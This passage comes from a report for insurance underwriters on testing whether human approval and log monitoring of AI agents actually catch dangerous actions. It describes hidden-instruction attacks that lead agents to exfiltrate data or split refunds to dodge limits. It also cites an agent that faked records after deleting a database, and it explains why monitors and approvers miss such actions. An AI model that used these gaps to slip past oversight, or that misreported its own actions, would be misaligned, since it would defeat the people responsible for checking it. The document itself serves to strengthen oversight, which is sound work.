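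The approver's incentives make this worse. The average request carries $20 of expected loss ($200,000 divided by 10,000). The approver pays none of that but has to do all of the reading.

Trust in the agent grows with use. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About a third said they had become less careful over time, and 21 percent said they approved by default. Fewer than half said they read requests carefully, and 57 percent were more willing to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted. These answers are self-reported, and actual habits are probably worse.

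Some of this trust is reasonable, since an agent that is nearly always right needs less checking than one that is often wrong. But people don't seem to add other safeguards as they check less. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that those who gave agents more independence tended to approve more actions without close review, but were no more likely to use other safeguards.

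Time pressure probably matters, though the evidence is less direct. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a fast tool. The retailer's employee has two and a half minutes per request only if they do nothing else, and just 18 seconds if the retailer sets aside one hour a day for approvals. However, Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between search tasks with and without time limits, so a longer deadline may not help much on its own.

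An attentive approver with plenty of time can still fail if the screen doesn't show what matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of an agent that may send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions lead it to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and the request doesn't show where the file's contents came from. The retailer's equivalent would be a refund to a customer whose payment details the agent had changed an hour earlier.

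Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. People who saw a short description of the action approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43 percent, and adding the user's original instructions and a full history reduced it to 33 percent. A fourth group saw the same facts as the third, arranged to show the combined effect of the agent's steps, and approved 24 percent, though the difference between these two groups could be due to chance.

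The typical decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 to 39 seconds with the fuller displays, so the fuller displays would not fit within the retailer's 18 seconds. People who saw the best display also refused 14 percent of the harmless requests, compared with 8 percent among those who saw the short description. At the retailer, a 14 percent refusal rate would wrongly delay about 28 customers a day, although approvers would probably refuse less often if dangerous requests were rare.

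Poor prompts also appear in real incidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Human review contributed to 105 of them, including 31 in which the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt may show a short command that runs a script, but not what the script does.

An approver may also see the danger but lack the authority to stop it. Refusing a refund can mean an angry customer and a question from a manager, while a wrong approval may not be discovered for months. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the requirement makes faulty algorithms seem legitimate. He proposed that agencies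 show evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. An underwriter could reasonably ask an applicant for the same evidence.

The experiments on approval found very different catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without a software background approved or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and people blocked these about 60 percent of the time. The table lists all seven as dangerous, although some were mild, such as buying $12 of travel insurance.

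| Experiment | Dangerous share of requests | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best display | 50% | 76% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 60% |
| Vance and colleagues, unchanging warnings | 37% | 87% at first, 55% after three weeks |
| Anthropic | One per session | 17% early, 5% after 50 prompts |

The catch rate is lowest where dangerous requests are rarest, as the research on visual search would predict. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because the experiments also differ in their participants, their tasks and how alarming the dangerous requests looked. In all of them, dangerous requests were far more common than the retailer's one in 10,000. An applicant that cites a catch rate from a short trial full of dangerous requests is probably overstating how well its approvers do on an ordinary day.

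### What a person adds to an automated check

Some applicants will have both a classifier and a human approver, and may expect credit for two layers. But the human approver can add little protection. In Anthropic's figures, the testers refused 6 commands that the classifier allowed, while the classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved. Both stopped another 137.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
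|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the classifier or the approval step could stop a command, together they would have caught 943 of 1,053, or 89.6 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for the classifier alone. At the retailer, an improvement of that size would prevent about $5,700 of losses a year, while the cheapest version of the approval step costs $20,000.

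The testers did even worse on the commands that the classifier missed than on the rest, perhaps because commands that looked harmless to the classifier also looked harmless to people. They caught 6 of those 116 commands, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. An applicant that multiplied the two miss rates to advertise its combined protection would therefore overstate the benefit.

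The result also depends on whether a person can overrule the classifier. If a person could release any command it blocked, and behaved like the testers, 800 of the 937 blocked commands would go through, and the two layers together would stop only 13 percent. A real approver would probably pay more attention to requests that came with a warning, and to a handful of requests rather than hundreds. Anthropic's experiment did not test this, but it matters in practice because Claude Code sometimes asks the user for permission after a block, and it returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

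A person can add more when they have information that the classifier lacks. In an earlier test, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. The person who gave the instructions can better judge what they agreed to. Some of the 52 actions were included because an employee had refused them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

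These rates apply to coding commands and may not hold for refunds. An underwriter who sees two layers should ask how many dangerous requests each one caught that the other missed, because that can't be calculated from two separate catch rates.

### Single prompts and whole plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of these plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. This difference does not necessarily mean that people think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones, or that the retailer should replace its 200 daily requests with a few bigger ones.

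That may be true, but the same gap could arise simply because a plan contains many steps and a user may reject it over any one of them. If users objected to each step 3 percent of the time, independently of the others, they would reject 39 percent of 16-step plans without paying any closer attention.

Developers also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a simpler design or having explained the task badly. These rejections are useful, but they don't show that the developer would notice a dangerous plan. Most individual commands are harmless, so even a careful user should approve nearly all of them. Anthropic makes this point about its own figures, although it still thinks such a high approval rate suggests reflexive clicking.

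*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval methods across agent products and finds that plans and previews of file changes give the reviewer the most information, while the common single-line command prompt gives the least. The benefit of approving plans may come from the content of the request rather than its size. In that case, the retailer could get some of that benefit by improving the information on its approval screen.

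Yan's experiment suggests that counting prompts is a poor way to tell whether an approval step has become a formality. A second group of 35 people set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could tell the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never do it. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but this group blocked only about 40 percent of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60 percent for people who were asked about each action. Most people in the rules group had chosen "ask" for most of their rules and then approved what the assistant asked for. Assignment to the groups wasn't fully random, because Yan recruited some of the rules group later.

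Approving a plan also leaves a gap, because the agent can depart from it afterwards. For example, a user could approve a sensible plan to reconcile invoices, and the agent could later read a document with hidden instructions that lead it away from the plan. An underwriter should give credit for plan approval only if software stops the agent, or requires new approval, when it goes beyond the plan.

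The retailer can reduce the number of decisions more safely by letting fixed rules handle the cases that don't need judgement. If the payment company sends refunds only to the card that paid, as the last section suggested, the approver can skip most ordinary refunds. Suppose this and similar rules left 10 requests a day instead of 200, and all five of the year's dangerous requests were still among them. One request in 500 would then be dangerous, and the approver would have 48 minutes for each decision. But no person would see a dangerous request that a rule wrongly let through, so the underwriter would have to examine the rules as closely as they examine the approver.

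### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Applicants with European business may cite Article 14 of the EU AI Act as evidence that they take human oversight seriously. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires companies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

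These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The new date covers stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The retailer's refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the law, but an agent that screens job applicants probably would be.

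The delay gives European standards bodies time to write detailed requirements. Data Protection Report notes that once the EU has published those standards, a company that follows them will be presumed to meet the matching duties in the Act. That presumption could reward effective oversight or just good paperwork, depending on whether the standards require evidence that overseers catch mistakes. Until they do, a statement that an approval step "complies with Article 14" does not give an underwriter a catch rate to use in pricing.

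### Warning signs

Snape (2026), in *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, reports a warning from the broker Lockton that insurers may underwrite and price autonomous transactions differently as human safeguards lose their effect. An underwriter can look for signs of this weakening in records that many approval systems already keep, and in a short conversation with the approver.

| Warning sign | Where to look | Possible innocent explanation |
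|---|---|---|
| One person handles more than about 50 requests in a sitting | Approval records and staff rota | Several people share one login |
| Most approvals take a few seconds | Times of each request and decision | The requests are simple |
| A $50,000 request takes no longer than a $50 one | The same records | The approver checked the large one beforehand |
| Nobody has refused or questioned a request all year | Approval records | Dangerous requests are rarer than expected |
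| The screen shows the action but not what led to it | A live demonstration | The approver looks up the history elsewhere |
| The approver has other urgent duties or a speed target | Interview and job description | The busy periods don't overlap |
| A refusal needs a manager's agreement | Interview and written procedure | The manager answers quickly and usually agrees |

A year without refusals is much stronger evidence that an approval step has become a formality than a month without them. If an approver receives five dangerous requests a year, one who catches 90 percent of them would have about a 1 percent chance of refusing none in a year, while one who catches 13.6 percent would have about a 51 percent chance. Over a month, the chances are about 69 and 94 percent, which are too close to tell the two approvers apart. This test depends on the estimate of five a year, so a year without refusals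 may also mean that the estimate is too high.

Most adults read about four words a second, so an approver who decides on a 60-word request in three seconds has not read all of it. A long decision time is weaker evidence that the approver did read the request, since they may have left it open while answering the phone. It helps to compare decision times between the morning and the late afternoon, and between the approver's first week and the most recent one. A steady fall while the requests stay the same suggests habituation, although some of the fall may come from ordinary skill.

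Underwriters should put little weight on an approver's confidence or knowledge of the risks. Yan's participants felt equally in control whichever method they used, even though one let through many more unwanted actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, 70 percent of those who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who didn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

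Care in related work does not guarantee careful approvals either. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. That difference could easily be chance. A retailer with excellent financial controls may still have an approver who approves everything without reading it. However, developers who looked at line-by-line comparisons of code changes approved several of the riskiest types of action less casually, perhaps because the habit of checking something concrete carries over.

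These signs are more useful for spotting a bad approval step than for confirming a good one. An approver who takes 40 seconds over each request and refuses a few every week may be refusing the wrong ones. If the records show none of these signs and the insurer is considering a large discount, the underwriter still needs a planted test, in which the approver unknowingly receives harmless imitations of dangerous requests.

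## Testing an approval step with planted requests

### What routine figures leave out

A perfect approver at the retailer would refuse the year's five dangerous requests and approve the other 49,995, or 99.99 percent, while a careless one would approve all 50,000. Rounded to one decimal place, both approval rates are 100.0 percent. An approver who wrongly refuses 1 percent of harmless requests adds about 500 refusals a year, and the total doesn't show whether they also refused the five dangerous requests.

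*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to build and test software, compares how often people overrule a machine with how often the machine is wrong. By that standard, an operator who never overrules a machine that makes mistakes is not really reviewing its work. The comparison is useful where mistakes are common. If one in 50 of the retailer's requests were wrong, a careful approver would refuse about four a day, and a week without refusals would be strong evidence that the approver wasn't checking them. With one dangerous request in 10,000, a week without refusals is almost no evidence of that. The retailer would also need to know the true error rate, but it learns about most errors from the approver.

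If the retailer knows that its insurer looks at decision times, it can lengthen them by disabling the "approve" button for the first 20 seconds, even if nobody reads more carefully. The questions approvers ask are better evidence of attention, because an approver who asks why the agent wants to refund a closed account has evidently read the request. But some approvers only ask about trivial things, such as missing order numbers, and an experienced approver may look up the answers without asking anybody.

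Workload figures show how much time an approver could spend on each request, but not how much they do spend. They can also overstate the benefit of adding approvers. If the retailer split its queue among four people, each would have more time and less fatigue, but would see a dangerous request only about once every 200 working days instead of every 50. People tend to miss dangers more often when they are rare, so some of the benefit might disappear.

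*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends examining the quality of people's overrides, their reports of near misses, and whether they were able to change the outcome. A simple version is for an underwriter to read ten refusals and ask the approver what looked wrong. Even good answers describe only the dangers the approver noticed. To calculate a catch rate, the underwriter also needs the number of dangerous requests that got through, which the approval records don't contain. In a planted test, the tester can count them because the tester created the requests.

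### Running the test

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, has proposed tests of this kind for the companies that develop the most advanced AI. Its paper *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) suggests inserting deliberate flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the people who review what the monitors flag. The paper reports that outside testers have tried this on AI monitors, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. The retailer therefore has few finished examples to copy, although it can borrow much of the method from airports and phishing exercises.

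The tester first needs written permission from the retailer's management. The permission should list the kinds of request the tester may imitate, the systems the test may touch, and who can stop it. A few people must know about the test in advance. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, sends testers through its checkpoints with hidden threat items. It notifies the airport's security director and the local police before testing starts, according to *TSA Covert Testing*, a 2019 report from GAO, the US Congress's audit office. At the retailer, telling the head of operations, one engineer and one member of the fraud team would probably be enough. The fraud team needs to know because a refused request might otherwise start a real investigation.

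The approver should know that tests happen, but not when. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Its employees knew it sent imitation phishing emails, and it assured them the results would not affect their jobs.

The tester then writes the requests. GAO reports that TSA inspectors base their scenarios on current intelligence and use only attacks that would kill people if they were real. The retailer's equivalent is a request that would lose it a lot of money, such as a bulk refund to cards that customers supposedly changed that morning, or an export of customer addresses to an outside company. The easiest way to make a request look real is to copy a genuine one and change the details that matter. The copy should include the sort of explanation the agent normally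 writes, because approvers may find it persuasive. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, when AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, people chose it 86 percent of the time.

Before using a planted request, the tester should show it to a careful colleague who has unlimited time and sees the same screen as the approver. If the colleague can't spot the danger, the screen is at fault, and the underwriter should record that as a separate problem.

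The test also needs harmless requests that look alarming, such as a $9,000 refund to a customer who cancelled a large furniture order, or 40 refunds in an hour for a product that the retailer has recalled. Without them, an approver could get a perfect score by refusing everything. No retailer can work that way for long, so somebody would soon overrule the approver or switch off the approval step, even though the refusals might seem fine to the insurer. Yan handled the same problem by measuring both how many unwanted actions people blocked and how many necessary actions still went ahead.

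Next, an engineer makes sure that approving a planted request has no effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a test becomes an incident if a wrong answer can change the live system. Anthropic avoided this in its study of paid testers by changing only the text on the screen. The retailer could attach a hidden mark to each planted request and have the payment software discard anything with that mark, after trying this on a copy of the system. If a planted request replaces a real one, the real one must go back into the queue.

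The engineer can also use the copy to check that refusals work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends testing whether a refusal blocks every route to the action and whether an altered request needs new approval. Its author's own approval queue failed this audit. If the retailer's agent could split a refused refund in two and try again, even a perfect approver would prevent little.

The planted requests should be spread over the day in the same pattern as the approver's real ones. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation-security research centre, cites a study of airport screeners whose detection fell after only ten minutes when they were busy. Planting all 20 requests at nine in the morning would therefore overstate how many the approver catches over a full day. The retailer's approver handles about a quarter of the day's requests in the first two hours,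 so about five of the 20 should arrive then. The tester should choose the exact times at random and cover every shift, including weekends if the agent runs then.

Random timing also makes the test harder to predict. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year-long phishing exercise of more than 13,000 emails. No employee got the same template twice, and the design made it harder for colleagues to warn each other. If several approvers share an office, the retailer should avoid giving them the same planted request on the same day.

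Before the test starts, the tester decides how to score the answers. Refusing a dangerous request counts as a catch, and so does holding it to ask a question that would have exposed the danger. An approval that the approver reconsiders ten minutes later is a miss if the money would already have gone. The tester should score dangerous and harmless requests separately. An approver who refuses 18 of 20 dangerous requests and only two of 20 alarming but harmless ones can tell the difference, while one who refuses 16 of the harmless ones as well is suspicious of almost everything.

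A test that starts in the approver's queue skips the software that decides what goes into the queue. Pistillo and colleagues would therefore place flaws across everything the agents do. At the retailer, the tester would plant dangerous actions among all 20,000 daily actions instead of the 200 that need approval. If the software sent 80 percent of the planted actions to the approver, and the approver caught half of those, the overall catch rate would be 40 percent. The underwriter needs the software's rate and the approver's rate separately to tell whether the software, the approval process or both need improvement.

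Finally, the retailer keeps testing, because a new approver, a busier season or a change to the agent can make an old result worthless. Two dangerous planted requests a week, or about 100 a year, are enough to show quickly if the approver's catch rate collapses. In a month with eight of these requests, an approver who catches 90 percent would have only a 0.5 percent chance of missing four or more, while one who catches 13.6 percent would have a chance of more than 99 percent. With another 100 alarming but harmless requests, the year's tests would equal one day of the approver's normal workload. Writing the requests and setting up the software would cost more, and the section on price covers who should pay.

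### How many planted requests are enough

Suppose the approver catches three of 20 dangerous planted requests, or 15 percent. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent confidence interval, a range of true catch rates reasonably compatible with the result, is wide, running from about 3 to 38 percent. For the retailer, this corresponds to expected losses of roughly $620,000 to $970,000 a year. The underwriter can still rule out a working approval step, because an approver with a true catch rate of 90 percent would almost never catch as few as three of 20.

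It takes more evidence to show that an approver is good. If the true catch rate is *c*, the chance of catching all *n* planted requests is *c*ⁿ. At a catch rate of 0.8, the chance of catching all 14 of 14 requests is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4.4 percent, and at lower catch rates it is smaller still. A perfect score on 14 requests therefore supports a catch rate of at least 80 percent at one-sided 95 percent confidence. Supporting a rate of at least 90 percent takes 29 out of 29, since 0.9²⁹ is about 4.7 percent.

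A short test that requires a perfect score takes little effort to run, but it fails most good approvers. Someone who catches 90 percent of dangerous requests would catch all 14 planted requests only 23 percent of the time. Longer tests can allow some misses and still support the same conclusion.

| Dangerous planted requests | Misses allowed to support a catch rate of at least 80% | Chance that an approver who catches 90% passes |
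|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 23% |
| 22 | 1 | 34% |
| 30 | 2 | 41% |
| 100 | 13 | 88% |

A sensible plan is to start with about 20 requests, which will expose a very bad approval step, and continue to 100 only if the first results look good. The underwriter and the retailer should agree on the numbers beforehand. Otherwise, the retailer could repeat a 14-request test until its approver passed. An approver who catches 80 percent of planted requests would pass at least one of five attempts about 20 percent of the time. The underwriter should ask for the results of every attempt, including any that the retailer abandoned.

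These calculations assume that each planted request is an independent test of the same catch rate. Fourteen requests planted in one morning, when an approver is unusually alert, provide much less evidence than fourteen spread over two months. The results also apply only to the approvers who were tested. If several people share the work, each should get planted requests in proportion to the real requests they handle. The combined catch rate then describes the team the insurer is covering, but it may not show that one person catches nothing.

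### Imitation threats at airports

Airports have the longest record of testing people this way. In threat image projection, software adds an X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. The screener gets immediate feedback and then has to examine the bag again without the added image. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these added images, seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The target was to add a threat to 2.9 percent of bags.

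To check whether the scores reflected real detection, the researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored higher on the imitation images also did better in the covert tests, with the odds of passing nearly one and a half times as high for each standard deviation of improvement in the score. This is good evidence that planted tests can distinguish better reviewers from worse ones.

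The scores were less accurate at predicting how many threats screeners would find. Screeners caught 79 percent of the items in the covert tests and a higher share of the imitation images. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who scores 90 percent should not expect to catch 90 percent of real threats. An underwriter likewise should not expect the retailer's planted-test result to match the share of real bad requests caught, although the gap at an airport doesn't show how large it would be for refunds.

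With about 100 images per screener, roughly 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners, and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues call 70 percent a minimum and recommend at least 80 percent before a score has consequences for the individual, which took 214 images per screener on average. Twenty planted requests might justify withholding a discount from the retailer, but not ranking its approvers or dismissing one.

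Test results can also depend on who runs the test. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) reports that the TSA hired a contractor to repeat covert tests at 40 airports where local staff had been running them. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, so the local scores had probably been too high. TSA officials suspected that local staff had failed to keep the tests secret. At seven of ten airports that GAO contacted, officials said it was hard to find testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap between the local and contractor results shrank over the next six months, after headquarters discussed the results with the airports' security directors.

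The retailer's managers would have a stronger reason to warn their approver if a discount depended on the result. An outsider should therefore choose the requests and when to plant them, and send the results directly to the underwriter.

Airports also show how a testing programme can itself become checkbox compliance. The TSA required every airport to report its imitation-threat results each month, but nearly 14 percent reported none in fiscal year 2013. Some had new X-ray machines that were incompatible with the software, so staff switched the tests off for long periods. Others had older machines and never sent in the results by hand. According to GAO, the TSA had no routine way to notice the missing reports. An underwriter should ask for the dated result of each planted request, since a statement that the retailer "conducts regular testing" could remain on file long after the tests stopped.

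### Phishing exercises

Many companies send their employees fake phishing emails, often with a short lesson for anyone who clicks the link. Ho and colleagues note that companies do this partly to satisfy regulators and insurers. In their randomised experiment, they sent these emails to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. Some employees received training when they clicked, while a control group saw only an error page.

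The training lowered the failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points on average. More than half of the training sessions lasted under ten seconds, and employees formally completed fewer than a quarter of them. Over the eight months, 56 percent of all employees clicked at least once. An earlier 15-month study of 14,000 employees, which Ho and colleagues summarise, found no benefit from training and some evidence of harm.

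Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* that only people who click receive the lesson, so a simple comparison of trained and untrained employees is misleading. After adjusting for this, they still found that people who engaged with the lesson were more likely to keep clicking than people who dismissed it. They suggest that mistakes without consequences may make people bolder, although the employees who chose to read the lesson may have differed in other ways.

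These results are a reason not to give the retailer credit for teaching its approver through planted requests, but the requests are still useful for measurement. They give a clearer result than a phishing test, because an employee can pass a phishing test by never opening the email, while an approver has to decide before the agent can continue.

The phishing experiment also shows how much the score depends on the difficulty of the test. Only 1.8 percent of employees clicked on an email about their Outlook password, but 30.8 percent clicked on one about vacation policy. The hospital could have reported that 98 percent or 69 percent of the same workforce resisted phishing, depending on which email it chose. An underwriter therefore needs to see the planted requests as well as the score. If the retailer used easy requests last year and hard ones this year, a fall in the catch rate may be due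 entirely to the harder requests.

### Objections to planted tests

Pistillo and colleagues expect planted tests to overstate real detection because people may be more careful while a test is running. Another reason to expect this is that people find common targets more easily than rare ones. With 100 planted requests a year, the retailer's approver would see 105 requests that look dangerous instead of five.

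The simplest remedy is to keep testing indefinitely. If the approver can't tell planted requests from real ones, any extra attention the testing prompts also protects against real fraud, so the test becomes part of the control. Airports use imitation threats partly for this purpose. A discount based on such a test should end if the testing ends. If the test is short, the underwriter can treat the result as optimistic. The chance that the approver was on guard casts much more doubt on good results than on bad ones, because an approver who catches three of 20 planted requests while possibly on guard is unlikely to do better after the test ends.

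Approvers may also learn to recognise the planted requests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some imitation threats look artificial. In an earlier survey, screeners thought about a third did. Scores rose over the four years at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or just more familiar with the images. The airport replaced at least 10 percent of its images each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest ones when the average score approaches 90 percent.

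To check for this problem after a round of tests, the tester can mix the planted requests with genuine ones and ask a colleague from the same team to tell them apart. If the colleague does much better than chance by noticing details unrelated to the danger, such as an odd account number or a missing order history, the next round needs more realistic planted requests. The tester should also delay feedback. An approver who learns immediately that a strange request was not a test may relax and assume it is safe. Buser and colleagues describe this risk at airports.

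Some employees may feel that the company is trying to trap them. The concern is reasonable, especially if managers discipline someone for a single miss. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which phishing exercises increased stress, and others in which employees welcomed them. Telling staff about the programme in advance removes some of the deception. A planted request also differs from ordinary entrapment because it doesn't tempt anybody to do something wrong. The approver does the same job as with any other request. The retailer should report results for the team and respond to a low score by changing the workload, the screen or the rules before blaming the person. If Hydari and colleagues are right about mistakes without consequences, the company still needs a reason to care about the result. A discount that depends on the catch rate provides one without punishing the approver.

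A test covers only the dangers the tester thought of, and this is the hardest objection to answer. A tester who plants only single bad refunds, for example, would miss the harmful combinations of permitted actions that Hossain and colleagues studied. The tester can also plant whole sequences of actions, using an invented customer so that no real account changes. Past incidents and specialists in attacking AI systems can suggest other sequences.

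It also helps to keep some requests secret from the retailer until the test, because a retailer that knows every planted request could train its approver to spot only those. Apollo Research did something similar when it tested the classifier in Claude Code. It gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks to learn from and held back another. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the classifier caught about half of the held-back attacks it had previously missed, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had seen.

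New kinds of fraud will appear that nobody has tested, so the underwriter should record which dangers the result covers. Suppose the tester plants four requests for each of five kinds of danger and the approver catches all 20. That supports a catch rate of at least 86 percent for that mix of dangers, but only 47 percent for any one kind. The TSA ran 280 tests for a single scenario in 2016. The retailer can't afford that many tests for every kind of danger, so it should use most of its planted requests on the few kinds that would cost the most.

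## Checking whether anyone reads the logs

The retailer's approver sees only 200 of the agent's 20,000 daily actions, so the log is the main place where the retailer could notice that one of the other 19,800 caused harm. An adjuster can use an unread log after a loss, but the retailer can limit an ongoing loss only if a person or program reads the log in time.

Early notice prevents more of a loss when the loss builds up slowly. Suppose a fraudster gets the agent to issue small refunds totaling $20,000 an hour, which would reach $200,000 after ten hours. The retailer loses $40,000 if an employee stops the agent after two hours, but the full $200,000 if nobody looks until the next morning. A single bulk refund of $200,000 leaves all at once, and reading the log an hour later helps only if the payment company can still reverse it.

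### What the log has to contain

An agent acts by making tool calls, which are requests to other software. Adjusters and monitors both need the log to include the details and result of each call. If an entry records only "refund issued: success", an adjuster can't trace the money and a monitor can't detect that 40 refunds went to the same card. Other fields matter more to one than to the other.

| Field | Reconstructing an incident | Noticing one in time |
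|---|---|---|
| Tool call, with its details, result and time | Essential | Essential, within minutes of the action |
| Identity and permissions the agent used | Shows how it got access | Reveals an agent acting outside its role |
| Approvals, refusals and overrides | Shows who allowed the action | Reveals an action that skipped its approval |
| Emails and documents the agent read | May show where a hidden instruction came from | Useful if software scans them |
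| Versions of the model, instructions and rules | Helps explain a change in behaviour | Rarely needed |
| Normal activity for the account | Helpful | Essential for spotting anything unusual |
| Who opened each alert and what they decided | Shows whether the company responded | Lets a colleague take over an unanswered alert |

Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act, and some companies save this text as an explanation of what happened. AIUC argued against relying on it when it responded to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The Board acknowledges in its report that the reasoning a model displays may differ from the steps it took. AIUC would keep records of tool calls, approvals and their consequences, and treat any reasoning summary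 as an "unverified explanation". It added that stored reasoning can expose private or legally protected information.

AIUC has some interest in the outcome, since its own standard calls for tool-call records, but the argument for those records holds up without AIUC's support. An agent might write that it had confirmed a customer's new address, and the tool calls would show whether it contacted the customer. Replit's agent faked thousands of records after deleting a database, which shows that an agent's own account can be false and is a reason to store the log where the agent can't change it.

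An agent's written reasoning is worth scanning for warnings. If the agent notes that it is splitting a refund to stay under the limit, that is a good reason to look at the account immediately. An adjuster shouldn't, however, treat innocent-sounding reasoning as evidence that nothing went wrong.

### Target's unanswered alerts

In late 2013, thieves stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the US retailer Target, and personal details of up to 70 million customers. Senate Commerce Committee staff reconstructed the theft in *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), using press accounts and outside experts' analyses, before Target had finished its own investigation.

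Target's antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on one of its servers around 28 November. On 30 November the thieves installed software there to send stolen data out, and a detection system from the security company FireEye raised urgent alerts. It raised more when the thieves updated their software on 2 December, the day the data began to leave. Target's security team didn't react, and it hadn't allowed FireEye's system to delete the software automatically. The thieves collected 11 gigabytes of data over about two weeks.

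Target learned of the theft from the US Department of Justice on 12 December. The company's investigators then went back through the logs and found the FireEye alerts, according to press reporting quoted by Schneier (2014) in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*. The logs had contained a usable warning for 12 days, and the first alerts came before any card data left Target's network.

The alert may have been easy to dismiss because it reportedly had the generic name "malware.binary". The committee's staff thought the team could have taken it for a false alarm if the system raised many of them. An "unusual activity" alert would have the same weakness for the retailer. Specific details, such as "31 refunds to one card in an hour, $14,600 so far", would give the reader a reason to act.

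Target's paperwork was in order. An outside assessor had found it compliant with the payment card industry's security standard that September.

### Equifax's silent monitor

The credit bureau Equifax received no alert during its 2017 breach because its network monitoring device had stopped inspecting encrypted traffic. GAO's *Data Protection* explains that the device, installed to detect signs of attack, needed a valid digital certificate (a file that identifies a server) to inspect that traffic. The certificate had expired about ten months before the breach, and encrypted traffic had continued to pass through the device uninspected.

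Attackers began taking data on 13 May, running about 9,000 database queries and removing the results in small amounts over roughly 76 days. On 29 July an administrator found the expired certificate during routine checks and replaced it. Once inspection resumed, they recognised signs of an intrusion, and Equifax took the affected website offline the next day.

The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) says Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical internet domains. The committee puts the period without inspection at 19 months, while GAO's dates imply about a year. Either way, a monitor that had stopped working looked for many months like one with nothing to report.

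Equifax also missed a warning because its recipient list was out of date. In March 2017 it circulated an official notice about the software flaw that the attackers later used, but the notice never reached the people responsible for the repair. The retailer could make the same mistake by sending its alerts to a shared mailbox or to an employee who has left.

Equifax still had the logs and used them to work out which commands the attackers had run and what data they had taken. If it had kept logs for only 30 days, the records of the first six weeks of the attack would have disappeared before the administrator noticed anything.

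### More alerts than people can read

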